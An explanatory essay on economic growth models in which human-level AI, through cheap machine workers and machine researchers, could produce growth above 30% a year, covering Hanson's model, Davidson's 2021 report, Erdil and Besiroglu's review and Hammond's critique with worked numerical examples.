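# Growth models in which human-level AI alone produces explosive economic growth

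## What explosive growth means and why workers that can be built would matter

Several economic models predict that world output would grow many times faster than it does today once machines could do the work of people. The prediction depends on how an economy gets more workers, and it holds even if no machine does a job better than a competent person. A company could buy a machine worker (the software and hardware that together do the work of one person) and have it running within months, and the more an economy produced, the more of them it could afford. A human worker takes about twenty years to grow up, and spending more money hardly changes that. The economist Robin Hanson wrote an early model of this kind in about 2001, and economists were still publishing new ones in 2026.

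The predicted outcome is usually called explosive growth, meaning that world output grows by more than 30% a year, the threshold that the researcher Tom Davidson used in a 2021 report. That is about ten times the 3.1% that the International Monetary Fund expects for 2026, according to ABC News' *IMF raises its forecast for world growth this year* (2026). *Explosive growth from AI automation* (Erdil and Besiroglu, 2023) also requires output to exceed 130% of its highest level in any earlier year, which excludes recoveries. If a disaster cut world output from 100 to 50 and rebuilding brought it to 75 the year after, output would have grown by 50% but would still be lower than before the disaster.

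### Growth rates and doubling times

Growth compounds, so small differences in the yearly rate turn into very large differences in how long output takes to double.

| Growth per year | Time for output to double | Output after ten years, starting from 100 |
|---|---|---|
| 2% | 35 years | 122 |
| 3% | 23 years | 134 |
| 10% | 7.3 years | 259 |
| 30% | 2.6 years | 1,379 |
| 100% | 1 year | 102,400 |

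The 2% row is roughly the rate at which output per person grew over the twentieth century. In *The Great Inflection?*, a 2023 debate, Clancy and Besiroglu compare this rate with growth of 20%. Ten years at 20% would bring about as much progress as ninety years at 2%, and Clancy notes that ninety years once took people from covered wagons to rocket ships. Supposing that AI comes to do most human tasks, Besiroglu put the chance of a tenfold rise in growth lasting at least a decade at 65%, and Clancy put it at 10% to 20%. Clancy is doubtful partly because economists built the models to explain growth of about 2%, and a simplification that is harmless at that rate might matter a great deal at 20%.

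A forecast of very fast growth can mean any of three things, and writers often shift between them. The first is a one-time rise in the level of output. Suppose automation makes the economy ten times as productive and has no further effect, while ordinary growth continues at 3% a year. If the change takes ten years, the economy grows about 30% a year during that time. If it takes fifty years, the economy grows about 8% a year. In both cases growth then returns to 3%. Erdil and Besiroglu treat this as a route to explosive growth in its own right, though whether growth becomes explosive depends on the size and speed of the rise.

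Explosive growth can also mean a permanently higher growth rate. The standard example is the Industrial Revolution, which raised world growth from near zero to over 2% a year, according to the survey *Economic growth under transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek, 2020).

The last possibility is a growth rate that keeps rising. Trammell and Korinek split it in two. In the milder version the growth rate climbs without limit, but output is still a finite number on every date. In the stronger version output reaches infinity on a particular date, which mathematicians call a finite-time singularity. An easy way to get one is to make the growth rate proportional to output. Start with output of 1 growing at 3% a year, and the equation gives

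Y(t) = 1 / (1 − 0.03·t)

where t is the number of years from the start. Output reaches 2 after about 17 years, 4 after 25 and 8 after 29. Each doubling takes half as long as the one before, so infinitely many of them fit into 33 years. Nothing real can do this, and Trammell and Korinek point out that physics also rules out ordinary exponential growth that goes on for ever. They read such equations as a description of the approach: growth speeds up for a while, until land, energy or some other limit that the equations left out begins to bind.

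### Machines, workers and ideas

Nearly all the models start from a production function, a formula that turns inputs into output. The common one is

Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a)

Y is output, K is capital (machines, buildings, computers), L is labor and A is the level of technology, which economists also call total factor productivity. The exponent a is the capital share, the fraction of income that goes to the owners of capital, and labor gets the rest. In rich countries the capital share has long been about a third, so Jones sets a to 1/3 in the textbook chapter *Growth and Ideas* (2007).

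With 8 workers, 8 machines and A equal to 1, the formula gives an output of 8. If the number of workers stays the same, the next 8 machines raise output by 2.1, the 8 after that by 1.5, and the 8 after that by 1.2. Doubling output to 16 takes 64 machines in total, and doubling it again takes 512. Economists call this diminishing returns to capital. Once each worker has several machines, another one adds little.

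Machines also have to be replaced as they wear out. If a machine costs one unit of output and a tenth of the machines wear out every year, 512 machines need 51 units of replacements a year, but the whole economy makes only 32. Growth stops long before that point, because all new investment goes into replacing old machines. The economist Robert Solow worked this out in 1956, and it is why growth theory treats the supply of workers as a serious constraint. If the number of workers doubles along with the number of machines, the problem goes away because output doubles too, and 16 of each make 16 units. Similarly, a second factory with the same equipment and the same number of staff produces as much as the first.

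In practice the number of workers grows slowly, and living standards have risen anyway. Most economists now accept the explanation that won Paul Romer a share of the 2018 Nobel prize, which is that ideas are nonrival, meaning that one person's use of an idea takes nothing away from anyone else. Jones (2019), in *Paul Romer*, gives the example that one more computer makes one worker more productive, while the code for the first spreadsheet made any number of workers more productive.

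In the textbook chapter's example, a new antibiotic costs $800 million to develop and $10 a dose to make. The first $800 million pays only for the formula, but the next $800 million makes 80 million doses because the formula doesn't have to be developed again. In the production function, A represents ideas. Doubling machines and workers doubles output, and doubling A as well quadruples it. So if an economy can expand its workers, machines and ideas together, its output grows by a larger proportion than they do.

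The formula also contains an assumption about how well machines can stand in for people, measured by the elasticity of substitution, σ. It is the percentage by which firms raise the number of machines they use per worker when machines become 1% cheaper relative to labor. A bicycle needs one frame and two wheels, so a maker with 100 frames and 20 wheels can build only ten bicycles, however cheap frames become. Frames and wheels are perfect complements, and σ is zero. Two brands of the same wheel are perfect substitutes, and σ is infinite, because the maker buys whichever costs less. When σ is below 1, the scarce input limits output, and the plentiful one earns a shrinking share of income as more of it is added.

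In the formula above, σ is exactly 1. *Economic Growth under Transformative AI* (Trammell and Korinek 2023, revised 2025), a shorter survey, puts σ at 1 or lower for capital and labor as they are today. If σ were below 1, the little economy with 8 workers would have a fixed upper limit on output even if machines never wore out. An ordinary machine needs a worker roughly as a frame needs a pair of wheels, but a machine worker adds to the supply of workers. How much that helps depends on whether machine workers can do every task, because a single essential task that machines cannot do (a weak link) may hold back the rest.

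### What a human-level ceiling limits

From here on, "human-level AI" means AI that does a task no better than a competent person. The human-level ceiling is the assumption that AI never gets past that point. The ceiling limits the quality of each piece of work, so a machine lawyer drafts a contract as good as a competent lawyer's but no better. It does not limit the number of machine lawyers, their speed, or the cost of an hour of their work. In a growth model, a machine that drafts ten such contracts while a person drafts one counts as ten workers. This simplification is poor for work in which every step has to wait for an experiment or another person.

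By one estimate, a human brain performs about 10^15 operations a second. If software could do a researcher's work with that much computation, Trammell and Korinek calculate that the Nvidia chips in existence in early 2026 could run about 10 million machine researchers, about as many as there are human researchers in the world. That capacity had been doubling roughly every ten months for six years, whereas human populations grow by a few percent a year at most. The brain estimate is rough and software may well need more computation, but if capacity kept doubling every ten months, needing ten times as much would delay reaching 10 million machine researchers by less than three years.

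Some AI safety proposals would deliberately limit AI to human level, which is one reason to ask what such a limit would change. Conjecture's *Cognitive Emulation* proposes building AI from parts that follow human reasoning, so that developers can keep its abilities within a human range. Other researchers would train AI purely to imitate people. *Conditioning Predictive Models* (2023) argues that there is no reason to expect such a system to outdo the people it copies, and Cohen and Hutter (2025), in *Imitation Learning is Probably Existentially Safe*, reject six arguments that it would threaten human survival. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) disputes that imitation would keep AI at human level, because the training text comes from a vast number of writers and millions of copies could pool what they know. Supporters of imitation also expect there to be many copies.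 *Just Imitate Humans*, an online discussion of the idea, lists as advantages that imitations could think much faster than a person and that developers could make very many of them.

### The two loops

The models get fast growth from one or both of two feedback loops. In one loop, people use output to build machine workers, which produce more output. Labor then becomes an accumulable input, meaning that people can increase its stock by reinvesting output, as they do with machinery. The 8 workers and 8 machines become 16 and 16, then 32 and 32, and diminishing returns never set in. In the simplest case, where machines can replace people entirely, the loop's speed depends on how much output people reinvest and on what Trammell and Korinek describe as "how many machines a machine can build per year".

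Erdil and Besiroglu put rough figures on this loop. They hold technology constant and assume machine workers are as productive as the average American worker. Growth then passes 30% a year if a machine worker costs about $15,000 and society reinvests a fifth of its output, an ordinary saving rate for a Western country. Using hardware prices of the time and the same figure for the brain, they estimated that a machine worker would actually cost about $15,000, which only just meets the condition. By their formula, at twice that price, society would have to save about a third of its output to reach the same growth rate. The price also covers only chips and electricity, so it fits an accountant better than a bricklayer, who would also need a robot body.

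In the other loop, machine researchers find ideas, the ideas raise output everywhere, and the extra output pays for more machine researchers. Karnofsky's 2021 essay *The Duplicator* argues that the human economy once ran on a similar loop. More people had more ideas, the ideas produced more food, and the food supported more people. The loop stopped when richer families began to have fewer children. Karnofsky then imagines a machine that makes exact copies of people, and argues that copying alone, with no gain in ability, would restart the loop.

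The essay's example begins with 100 people who make 100 units of goods a year. For every ten units, a machine can make one more copy of a person, no cleverer than the original. The ideas of 100 people raise everyone's productivity by 5% a year. Output grows at 5% a year with new ideas alone and at 10% with copying alone. With both, and with more people producing proportionally more ideas, growth starts at about 15%, passes 30% within ten years and keeps rising.

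The example favors the loop by assuming that the hundredth idea is as easy to find as the first. In most fields, research has needed more and more people to sustain the same rate of progress. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (2026), which applies the loop to AI research itself, lists this as one of two main frictions. The other is compute, the processing power of the chips used to train and run AI systems, because researchers need it for experiments and adding researchers does not add compute. Trammell and Korinek conclude that machines able to do all the work of production would speed up growth dramatically even if people still did the research. Machines that did only the research might not, because ideas could get harder to find faster than the extra researchers could make up for it.

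## Machine workers as a form of capital: Hanson's model

Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence*, took a standard growth model and let firms buy workers in the same way as they buy computers. Hanson had already announced the main result, that growth could easily become ten times faster or more, in *Economic Growth Assuming Machine Intelligence* (1998), a short message to a mailing list. The model has three inputs:

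Y = A·L^b·K^a·M^c

M stands for ordinary computers, such as the laptop on an accountant's desk, which help people work without replacing them. K is all other capital. Hanson counts education and training as part of K, so the exponent b covers only raw labor and is much smaller than the two thirds in the textbook formula. The unusual part is the definition of labor:

L = H + U

H is the number of human workers and U is the number of machine workers. Each machine worker adds exactly as much labor as one person. The two differ only in supply, because the human population grows at a fixed rate while firms can buy as many machine workers as they want at the same price P as any other computer.

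In these equations, a machine that did the work of two people would have the same effect as two human-level machines, each at half the price. Hanson later wrote in *Economics Of The Singularity*, an essay in IEEE Spectrum, that human-level machine intelligence would be enough for a revolutionary speed-up.

### When a machine worker is worth buying

A firm compares the wage of a human worker with the yearly cost of owning a machine worker. That cost consists of the interest on the purchase price and the value that the machine loses as new ones get cheaper. Hanson ignores wear and tear, so the firm buys when

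wage ≥ P × (interest rate + yearly rate at which P falls)

Suppose the interest rate is 5% and computer prices halve every two years, a continuous fall of about 35% a year. A machine worker then has to earn about 40% of its price each year. To replace someone who earns $60,000, a firm would pay up to about $150,000. If prices were steady, it would pay up to $1.2 million, because it would have no reason to wait for a lower price.

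Until the price gets low enough, U is zero and wages rise along with output per person, as they have in the past. After that, firms buy machine workers until another one would earn no more than an ordinary computer at the same price. Human workers then compete with machines whose price halves every two years, and if the interest rate is steady, wages halve every two years too. Hanson compares this to Malthus's theory of population, because the number of workers grows faster than output and each worker's share shrinks. People could still become much richer, but only if they owned capital.

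### From 4.3% to 45%

The growth formula follows from asking how fast each input grows. When growth is steady, ordinary capital grows at the same rate as output, g. Computers grow faster, at g plus the rate p at which their price falls, because the value of the stock keeps pace with output while each unit gets cheaper. Human labor grows at the rate of population growth, n. Each input contributes its own growth rate times its exponent, and solving for g gives, before the switch to machine workers,

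g = (technology growth + b·n + c·p) / (1 − a − c)

Once nearly all workers are machines, labor also grows at g + p. The exponent b moves over to join c, and population growth drops out:

g = (technology growth + (b + c)·p) / (1 − a − b − c)

Hanson sets b to .25, a to .5 and c to .02. He assumes that population grows 1.5% a year, technology improves 1% a year and computer prices halve every two years.

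| | Before the switch | After the switch |
|---|---|---|
| Technology growth | 1.0 | 1.0 |
| Population growth | .25 × 1.5 = 0.4 | 0 |
| Falling computer prices | .02 × 34.7 = 0.7 | .27 × 34.7 = 9.4 |
| Sum | 2.1 | 10.4 |
| Divided by | .48 | .23 |
| Growth of output per year | 4.3% | 45% |
| Time for output to double | 16 years | 18 months |

The 45% is an instantaneous rate, and with compounding output would be about 57% higher after a full year.

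Most of the increase comes from the row on computer prices. If prices stopped falling at the moment of the switch, the right-hand sum would be 1.0 and growth would stay at 4.3%. In this version of the model, replacing people with machines does little by itself to raise growth, because Hanson's exponents add up to only .77. Doubling people, machines and everything else would raise output by only about 70%, as might happen if land or some other fixed resource limited it. Hanson chose such strongly diminishing returns to be conservative.

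The growth rate depends heavily on the size of that shortfall. When Hanson raises the exponents by a fifth, and lowers technology growth to keep the starting rate about the same, the doubling time after the switch falls below six months. Trammell and Korinek put natural resources' share of income below 5% and see no clear rise in it. If land is the only fixed input and has a share of .05, technology growth of 1% a year produces output growth of 20% a year, even if the price of machine workers stays constant.

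Hanson expected readers to find 45% growth incredible, and pointed to an earlier projection based on the history of world growth. Its median forecast was that the world economy would start doubling every one or two years around 2025. World growth in 2026 is still about 3%, so that projection was at least too early, though the model itself contains no dates.

### Human-only jobs, gradual automation and learning by doing

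People may keep wanting some services from other people, for example because they see status in being served by a human. If such jobs keep a .05 share of output, a fifth of labor's original .25, output doubles every 27 months instead of every 18, which is still growth of about 36% a year. By the same formula, a share of about .07 would bring growth below 30%. Wages also behave differently, rising with output as long as human-only jobs keep a constant share of it.

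Another weakness of the basic model is that machines go from doing none of the human jobs to being equally good at all of them. Hanson therefore works out a version with a range of jobs, from those where people have a small advantage over computers to those where they have a large one. Machines take over the jobs in that order. In Hanson's example, the human advantage is three times as large in the job three quarters of the way up the range as in the job one quarter of the way up. If computer prices halve every two years and output per person grows 22% a year during the transition, machines go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters in about four years. Growth before and after the transition is much as in the basic model. However, this version sets σ between jobs at 1, so a few slow human jobs cannot stop the rest of the economy from growing. Later models with a lower σ are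 less favorable to fast growth.

In the model so far, technology improves at a fixed pace regardless of the economy's output. Hanson also tries learning by doing, in which technology improves with the economy's total output to date, and computers get cheaper with the total experience of using them. (Davidson's 2021 report models research directly.) Hanson sets the strength of both effects to match past growth of 4.3%. If machines then take over enough work to lower labor's exponent from .25 to .241, the economy's doubling time drops from 16 years to 13 months. At .24, steady growth is no longer possible and the growth rate rises without limit.

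Relying heavily on this variant would be a mistake. The tiny change has a huge effect because the chosen values put the economy right next to the point where growth runs away. In the main version, the same change from .25 to .241 only shortens the doubling time from 16 years to 14.

### What a machine worker has to cost

Much of the later literature drops Hanson's diminishing returns and lets the exponents on capital and labor sum to 1. Trammell and Korinek describe a model of this kind, inspired by Hanson and later work by Sasaki, in which a machine worker has a fixed price. The numbers in the following example are illustrative and don't come from any of these authors.

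Each worker produces $100,000 a year using $300,000 of capital. The capital share a is 0.4, people save 25% of output, and 5% of all capital wears out every year. Technology does not improve. Once machine workers are on sale, firms divide their money between ordinary capital and machine workers so that the last dollar earns the same in both. Because a is 0.4, they put 40% into ordinary capital and 60% into machine workers.

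At a price of $10,000 per machine worker, every $100,000 invested buys $40,000 of equipment and six machine workers to use it, which together produce about $131,000 a year. The next $100,000 buys the same package and adds another $131,000, so returns don't diminish. Saving 25% of output adds about 33% to the capital stock each year, and wear removes 5%, which leaves growth of 28% a year.

| Price of a machine worker | Yearly output per dollar of capital | Long-run growth per year |
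|---|---|---|
| $100,000 | $0.33 | 3% |
| $10,000 | $1.31 | 28% |
| $1,000 | $5.21 | 125% |

The economy approaches these rates once machine workers far outnumber people. Economists call a model in which output is proportional to capital an AK model, after the equation Y = A·K. Here K includes the machine workers, and A is a constant that reflects their price and the level of technology.

Machines replace human labor equally well in all three rows, so whether growth is ordinary or explosive depends on the price of a human-equivalent machine. Growth passes 30% at a price of about $8,900, somewhat below the $15,000 that Erdil and Besiroglu calculated with different inputs.

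Machine workers can be cheap enough to replace people but too expensive to sustain growth. Under Trammell and Korinek's condition, firms buy them at a price below $450,000, because a human worker adds $60,000 a year and ordinary capital earns about 13%. Suppose machine workers cost $300,000. Firms buy them until there are three for every person, and output per person settles at about $340,000, compared with about $140,000 without them. Growth then ends because all saving goes into replacing what wears out. Growth continues indefinitely only if the price is below about $230,000.

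For some tasks the price is already low. Epoch AI's *How many digital workers could OpenAI deploy*, from October 2025, estimates that OpenAI's GPT-5 could do a coding task for $1 to $10 that would take a person an hour and cost $50 to $100 in pay. It also estimates that OpenAI's hardware could run about 7 million such workers (with a range of 400,000 to 300 million), but they could do only some of the tasks in a job. Hanson's U counts machines that can take over all of a person's work, so a machine that does half of it, however cheap, belongs partly in M, with the accountant's laptop.

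### Falling prices, factories and delays

Hanson assumes that computer prices fall at a steady rate regardless of demand. Recent measurements of how fast AI prices are falling vary widely. Roodman (2026), in *The plunging price of thought*, found that the cost of reaching a given score on a set of benchmarks has fallen by a factor of 13 a year since 2023. That is about six times as fast as the fall in the price of compute, according to Roodman and Bye (2026), in *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology*.

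Zhu (2026), in *The Price of Intelligence*, studied the prices that companies post for using their models. Tracking the price of the same model over time, the usual method of statistical agencies, shows a fall of only about 10% a year. After adjusting for quality, Zhu found that prices halved roughly every eleven months. But the cost of a completed task stopped falling, because newer reasoning models write much more text before they answer, and customers pay for all of it.

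Putting these rates into Hanson's formula, with everything else unchanged, gives very different economies:

| How fast the price of a machine worker falls | Time for output to double after the switch |
|---|---|
| Not at all (Zhu, per completed task) | 16 years |
| 10% a year (Zhu, same model over time) | 4.3 years |
| Half every two years (Hanson) | 18 months |
| Half every eleven months (Zhu, adjusted for quality) | 9 months |
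| By a factor of 13 a year (Roodman) | Under 3 months |

The cost per completed task is probably the closest to what the model needs, because employers pay workers to get jobs done. But Zhu could measure it only over a short period, and customers who pay more per task may be getting harder tasks done.

Demand also affects prices. SemiAnalysis' *The Great GPU Shortage* reports that rents for Nvidia's H100, a chip for running AI, rose 40% when demand for AI models jumped. In October 2026 customers were still paying $2.74 an hour to rent an H100, according to EconoTimes' *H100 Rental Measures Diverge, With Transactions at $2.74 an Hour* (2026). Sevilla's *Is a compute crunch coming?* (2026) estimates that demand for AI output is growing much faster than the capacity to supply it. If machine workers could replace people entirely, demand would grow far more, and the price might rise just when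 Hanson's formula requires it to fall.

The assumption that firms can produce any kind of capital instantly is even less realistic. In the worked example, where a machine worker costs $10,000, instant adjustment would raise output per person from $100,000 to about $406,000 on the first day. Firms would have to turn $176,000 worth of buildings and equipment per person into machine workers overnight. If they had to pay for machine workers out of new saving, the first year's saving of $25,000 per person would buy two and a half machine workers per person. Output would still roughly double once those were at work, so growth would start more slowly than with instant adjustment but still be very fast.

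Persistent delays matter more. If every investment takes an extra year to come into use, growth of 3% hardly changes, but growth of 28% falls to about 22% and growth of 125% falls to about 71%. The faster an economy grows, the more it loses by waiting a year for new machines. A realistic delay for chip plants and robot factories may be longer.

Chip supply has so far kept pace with Hanson's model, in which the number of machine workers grows by a factor of 2.2 a year after the switch. According to Epoch AI's *AI chips*, the computing power of AI chips sold each quarter has grown by a factor of about 2.5 a year since 2024. But this growth started from a small base. Epoch AI's *Economic impact of AI* estimates that US investment in AI data centers and their equipment rose from 0.7% of national output earlier in the AI boom to 1.4% in early 2026, and that share cannot keep doubling for long.

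Li and Bye (2026), in *Hundreds of millions of AI agents are coming*, calculate that chips made over the next two years could run tens to hundreds of millions of agents on the most capable models. The supply of fast memory limits how many chips companies can make, and data center construction could delay their use. Even at the top of that range, agents would be fewer than the world's human workers, although an agent can work day and night. The growth rates in the worked example apply only once machine workers far outnumber people.

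### Hammond's critique

Samuel Hammond's *The Limits to (Explosive) Growth* (Foundation for American Innovation, 2023) objects to the whole approach, targeting Davidson's 2021 report and the paper by Erdil and Besiroglu. Hammond's central objection is that AK models require the exponent on capital to be exactly 1, so that output is proportional to capital. If the exponent is slightly lower, diminishing returns eventually halt growth, and if it is slightly higher, output goes to infinity.

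This is true of the worked example, but the slowdown can take a long time. If machine workers cost $10,000, capital at first grows 28% a year. With an exponent of .95 instead of 1, it is still growing at 18% a year after the capital stock has grown a thousandfold. With Hanson's exponent of .77, the rate would by then have fallen to 2%. An exponent slightly below 1 therefore makes little difference for decades, but one far below 1 ends explosive growth unless something else drives it. In Hanson's model, falling computer prices drive it, so the knife-edge objection does not apply.

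Hammond also argues, following the economist Thomas Philippon, that technology improves by roughly constant amounts rather than constant percentages, so its growth rate fades over time. That would make little difference to Hanson's result, since the 45% falls only to 41% even with no growth in general technology. But the steady fall in computer prices is also technological progress, and if that faded too, growth would fade with it. Hammond's point that new ideas are getting harder to find mainly concerns models with a research sector.

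Hammond also argues that increasing returns in one business do not add up to increasing returns for an economy. A pizzeria may get more efficient as it expands, but people eventually have enough pizza and want hamburgers. This objection does not apply to Hanson's main model or the worked example, because neither relies on increasing returns. Hammond adds that Qatar's practically unlimited supply of migrant workers has made each of them worth very little to employers. Hanson would agree, since wages also collapse in the model, but total output still grows quickly.

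The argument about consumers is more troublesome. Hammond asks who would buy all this output when people have only 24 hours a day to enjoy it. In the worked example people consume three quarters of output, so consumption grows as fast as production, but the model assumes that they want ever more of the same things. They might prefer to spend the money on other people's time. Hammond notes that baristas in Washington earn over $17 an hour even though machines can already pour coffee. This is the same as Hanson's case of human-only jobs, where a share of about .07 keeps growth below 30%. If people spent a growing part of their income on such services, the slowdown would be larger.

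Finally, Hammond doubts that institutions could survive such a pace, and compares it to acceleration in a car. A passenger can survive going from 0 to 60 miles an hour in four seconds, but going from 60 to 600 in the same time may be deadly. Hammond considers China's growth of around 10% a year a poor precedent, because China started from a much lower level and was catching up. Hammond expects AI to speed up growth, perhaps dramatically, but only for a while, and struggles to imagine sustained growth of 30%. Hanson's equations leave out planning permission, property law and the time a company needs to reorganize, so they can't be used to answer this objection.

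## Machine researchers and the production of ideas: Davidson's 2021 report

In Hanson's main model, technology improves at a fixed pace no matter who does the research. Davidson's 2021 report, *Could Advanced AI Drive Explosive Economic Growth?*, examines models in which the pace depends on the number of researchers, and output can fund more of them. The foundation Open Philanthropy wanted to know whether economics gives a good reason to dismiss forecasts of transformative AI this century. Davidson wrote the report for the foundation and concluded that economics does not give one.

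The argument is partly historical and rests on the loop of people, ideas and output that Karnofsky describes. Davidson dates the end of the loop to about 1880, when the richest countries went through the demographic transition, the shift to smaller families as incomes rose. Davidson then imagines Google announcing robots that can do any task a human laborer does at a lower cost, which would restart the loop. The robots would not need to do the work any better than people.

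### Ten thousand years of growth

According to Davidson's figures, the annual growth rate of world output took about 6,000 years to rise from 0.03% to 0.3%, and then only a few centuries to reach 3%. The population loop would produce this pattern, because each gain in output supports more people, who then make the next gain sooner.

If the loop is real, places with more people should also have advanced faster. The economist Michael Kremer tested this in 1993 on five regions that lost contact with each other about 10,000 years ago: Flinders Island, Tasmania, Australia, the Americas and Eurasia. All five started with hunter-gatherers. By 1500, their ranking by technology was the same as their ranking by initial population. Five regions can be ranked in 120 ways, so this is unlikely to be luck. But large regions may have had other advantages, which Davidson lists as a question for further research.

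David Roodman fitted a curve to estimates of world output going back to 10,000 BCE. Growth along the curve speeds up as output rises, and output reaches infinity in 2047. Roodman's full model allows for random ups and downs. Its median forecast for the first year of explosive growth is 2043, with an 80% range from 2034 to 2065. It predicted growth of 7% for 2020, about twice the average of the previous two decades. Davidson built a variant that starts from recent growth rates. Its median is 2082, but its 80% range runs from 2035 to 2870, too wide to be of much use.

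The early data are also very poor. Davidson thinks growth may have been roughly constant from 5000 BCE to 1600. Growth would then have made one slow jump between 1500 and 1900, as the researcher Ben Garfinkel has suggested, with no long acceleration before it. Roodman found that moving every data point to the edge of its error range changes the forecast by less than five years. This is only limited reassurance, because growth was certainly slower in the distant past than it is now, and a curve of this type will accelerate whenever growth has risen on average, whatever the reason.

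Davidson infers from history that if AI let labor grow with output again, economic growth would probably start to accelerate again. He does not use the curve as a forecast, because it assumes that population rises with output. That has not been true in rich countries since 1880, and income per person in the United States has grown at a steady 1.8% a year since about then.

### How research becomes technology

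Models with a research sector usually contain some version of this equation:

yearly growth of A = c·N / A^(1/r)

N is the number of researchers, human or machine, and c is a constant. Twice as many researchers improve technology twice as fast. But A is also in the denominator, so the same researchers achieve less as technology advances and the easy ideas run out. How much less depends on r, the number of times technology doubles when cumulative research doubles once.

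The economist Nicholas Bloom and colleagues compared US research effort with productivity growth over about 80 years. Their 2020 estimate, as Erdil and Besiroglu report it, comes to an r of about 0.32 for the economy as a whole. Doubling all the research done so far would therefore raise technology by only 25%. After technology has doubled, it takes almost nine times as many researchers to keep it growing at the same rate. (Davidson writes the equation with an exponent φ, which Bloom and colleagues put at −2.1, and r is 1/(1 − φ).)

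Economists call this kind of model semi-endogenous. Research within the model produces growth, but the long-run growth rate depends on population growth, which is set outside the model. If the number of researchers grows by 3% a year, technology grows 0.32 times as fast, or about 1% a year. This fits the twentieth century fairly well, since the number of researchers grew exponentially while incomes grew at a steady rate. Davidson thinks there is about a 75% chance that semi-endogenous models explain this period. Some economists see institutions such as property rights as more fundamental, and Erdil and Besiroglu give that view some weight.

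The same models imply that economic growth will slow without AI, because population growth is slowing and the fraction of people who do research cannot rise forever. One projection from 2017 has income per person growing by an average of only 0.45% a year until 2100.

If the models Davidson examined are roughly right, growth probably stopped accelerating mainly because families got smaller, rather than because ideas got harder to find. Davidson compared Bloom's estimate with one that Charles Jones made from ten thousand years of data, which implies a much higher r. In the models, growth accelerates at either value of r if population rises with output, and settles to a steady rate at either value if it does not.

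### If machines do all the work

Suppose machines make all the goods and do all the research. Output is then Y = A·K, where K includes the machine workers, as in the AK models of the previous section. If people reinvest a fraction s of output and nothing wears out,

growth rate of K = s·A

With fixed technology this is a constant. But some of the machines are researchers. If C is the total amount of research done so far, the definition of r makes A proportional to C^r, so

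growth rate of K = constant × C^r

C keeps rising as long as some machines do research, so the growth rate keeps rising too, and nothing in the equation limits it. This is true for any r above zero, though a low r makes the acceleration more gradual.

The equations also imply that growth would accelerate gradually. In the long run, K becomes proportional to C^(1+r), and the growth rate of C becomes proportional to C^r. With r at 0.32, each doubling of C raises its growth rate by 25%, so the next doubling takes four fifths as long. If one doubling takes five years, the next takes four and the one after that 3.2, and infinitely many doublings fit into 25 years. With r at 0.1, they fit into about 75 years. Depreciation does not change the result if machine workers are cheap enough for their number to start growing.

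### If machines do only the research

Now suppose that machines do all the research but people still make all the goods, with ordinary machines to help them. Output follows the standard production function, Y = A·K^a·L^(1−a), where L includes only people. The capital share a is 0.4, so labor's share is 0.6.

Over time K grows in proportion to output. If K rises as fast as Y, the formula implies that each doubling of A doubles output 1/(1 − a) times, or about 1.67 times, because better technology also pays for more equipment. It is then possible to follow a single increase in research around the loop:

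1. Cumulative research doubles once.
2. Technology doubles r times, which is 0.32.
3. Output doubles r/(1 − a) times, which is 0.32/0.6, or 0.53.
4. The extra output pays for 0.53 further doublings of research.

The next round adds 0.28 doublings, the one after that adds 0.15, and the whole series adds up to about 2.1 doublings. Research has increased, but the process fades out. Growth would explode only if r/(1 − a) were greater than 1, because each round would then be larger than the one before.

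Machine research still raises growth in this case. If the human population grows by 1% a year, these equations give long-run output growth of 1.5% a year with human researchers and 2.1% with machine researchers. There could also be a burst of growth at the start. Suppose technology is growing 1% a year and the number of researchers suddenly rises tenfold and then stays there. Technology grows 10% a year at first, but after ten years it is 57% more advanced and its growth has slowed to 2.4% a year.

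The figure 1 − a is the share of income that goes to people, the one input this economy cannot build. More generally, growth runs away if r is larger than the share of income that goes to inputs nobody can make more of. When machines do everything, that share is zero, so any positive r is enough. Erdil and Besiroglu express the same condition in terms of the inputs that people can build, and calculate that the exponents on these must add up to more than 0.68. Hanson's cautious exponents add up to 0.77, so with machine researchers his economy would meet the condition even if computer prices stopped falling. Before 1880 the fixed input was land, and for growth to run away its share had to be below about a third, which Davidson considers plausible.

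Davidson also considers an economy in which machines do part of the work in both research and production. The test figure is then r/(1 − a) multiplied by the share of research income that goes to machines. If that share is 0.4, as in production, the figure is about 0.2. It reaches 1 when machines earn three quarters of the income in both research and production. On current trends that will not happen within a couple of decades, though Davidson thinks it could by the end of the century.

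Davidson still expects that automating research alone would lead to explosive growth, mainly because working out how to automate a task is itself research. Machine researchers could therefore find ways to automate production, and the economy would move from the case that fails the test to the one that always passes. Whether they could do this quickly is an empirical question, and robots are the obvious difficulty. Davidson's other reason is that research on chips and AI software has had much higher returns than research in general, which is the starting point of Davidson, Halperin and colleagues (2026), in *When Does Automating AI Research Produce Explosive Growth?*

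In the 2021 report, Davidson puts the chance of explosive growth by 2100 at about 30%. His lower bounds are 30% for the chance that sufficiently advanced AI arrives in time, and one third for the chance that explosive growth follows if it does. The first bound predates today's AI systems, so the second is more useful. Economists in an earlier survey were far more doubtful. All of them thought it at least 90% likely that growth in income per person would average less than 5% a year through 2100, but they were not asked about AI.

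### Erdil and Besiroglu's review

In their 2023 review, Erdil and Besiroglu make three arguments for explosive growth. The research loop above is the one they trust most. The other two are that cheap machine workers could multiply quickly even without technological progress, and that automation could cause a one-time rise in output large and fast enough to count as explosive growth.

The size of that one-time rise depends on the automation share f and on σ, which here measures how easily one task replaces another. If machines can do practically unlimited work on the automated tasks, and the people they replace move to the remaining ones, output rises by a factor of

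(1/(1 − f))^(1/(1 − σ))

With 90% of tasks automated and σ at 0.5, output rises a hundredfold. Growth would average over 30% a year if the rise took less than about 17 years. With 75% automated and σ at a third, output rises only eightfold, and the rise would have to take less than eight years for growth to average that much. Erdil and Besiroglu rely less on this argument than on the other two, partly because machine labor would not be unlimited. They estimated in 2023 that all the computing hardware in the world could run at most 100 million human-level workers.

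None of the three arguments depends on AI being better than people. Machine workers only need to match the average American worker, and the hundredfold rise comes from having a great many machines on each automated task. The ideas equation likewise includes the number of researchers but not their ability. This may be too optimistic, because if some ideas come only to people of rare ability, a million merely competent machine researchers might never find them.

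If AI never exceeds human level, consumer demand might also limit growth. Doubling the human population doubles the number of consumers. If machine workers double and consume nothing themselves, each person has to consume twice as much, and people might want better goods rather than more of the same. Erdil and Besiroglu accept that this would make explosive growth harder if AI did not speed up research, but argue that raising everyone in a country to the living standard of its richest residents would multiply output many times over without any new technology.

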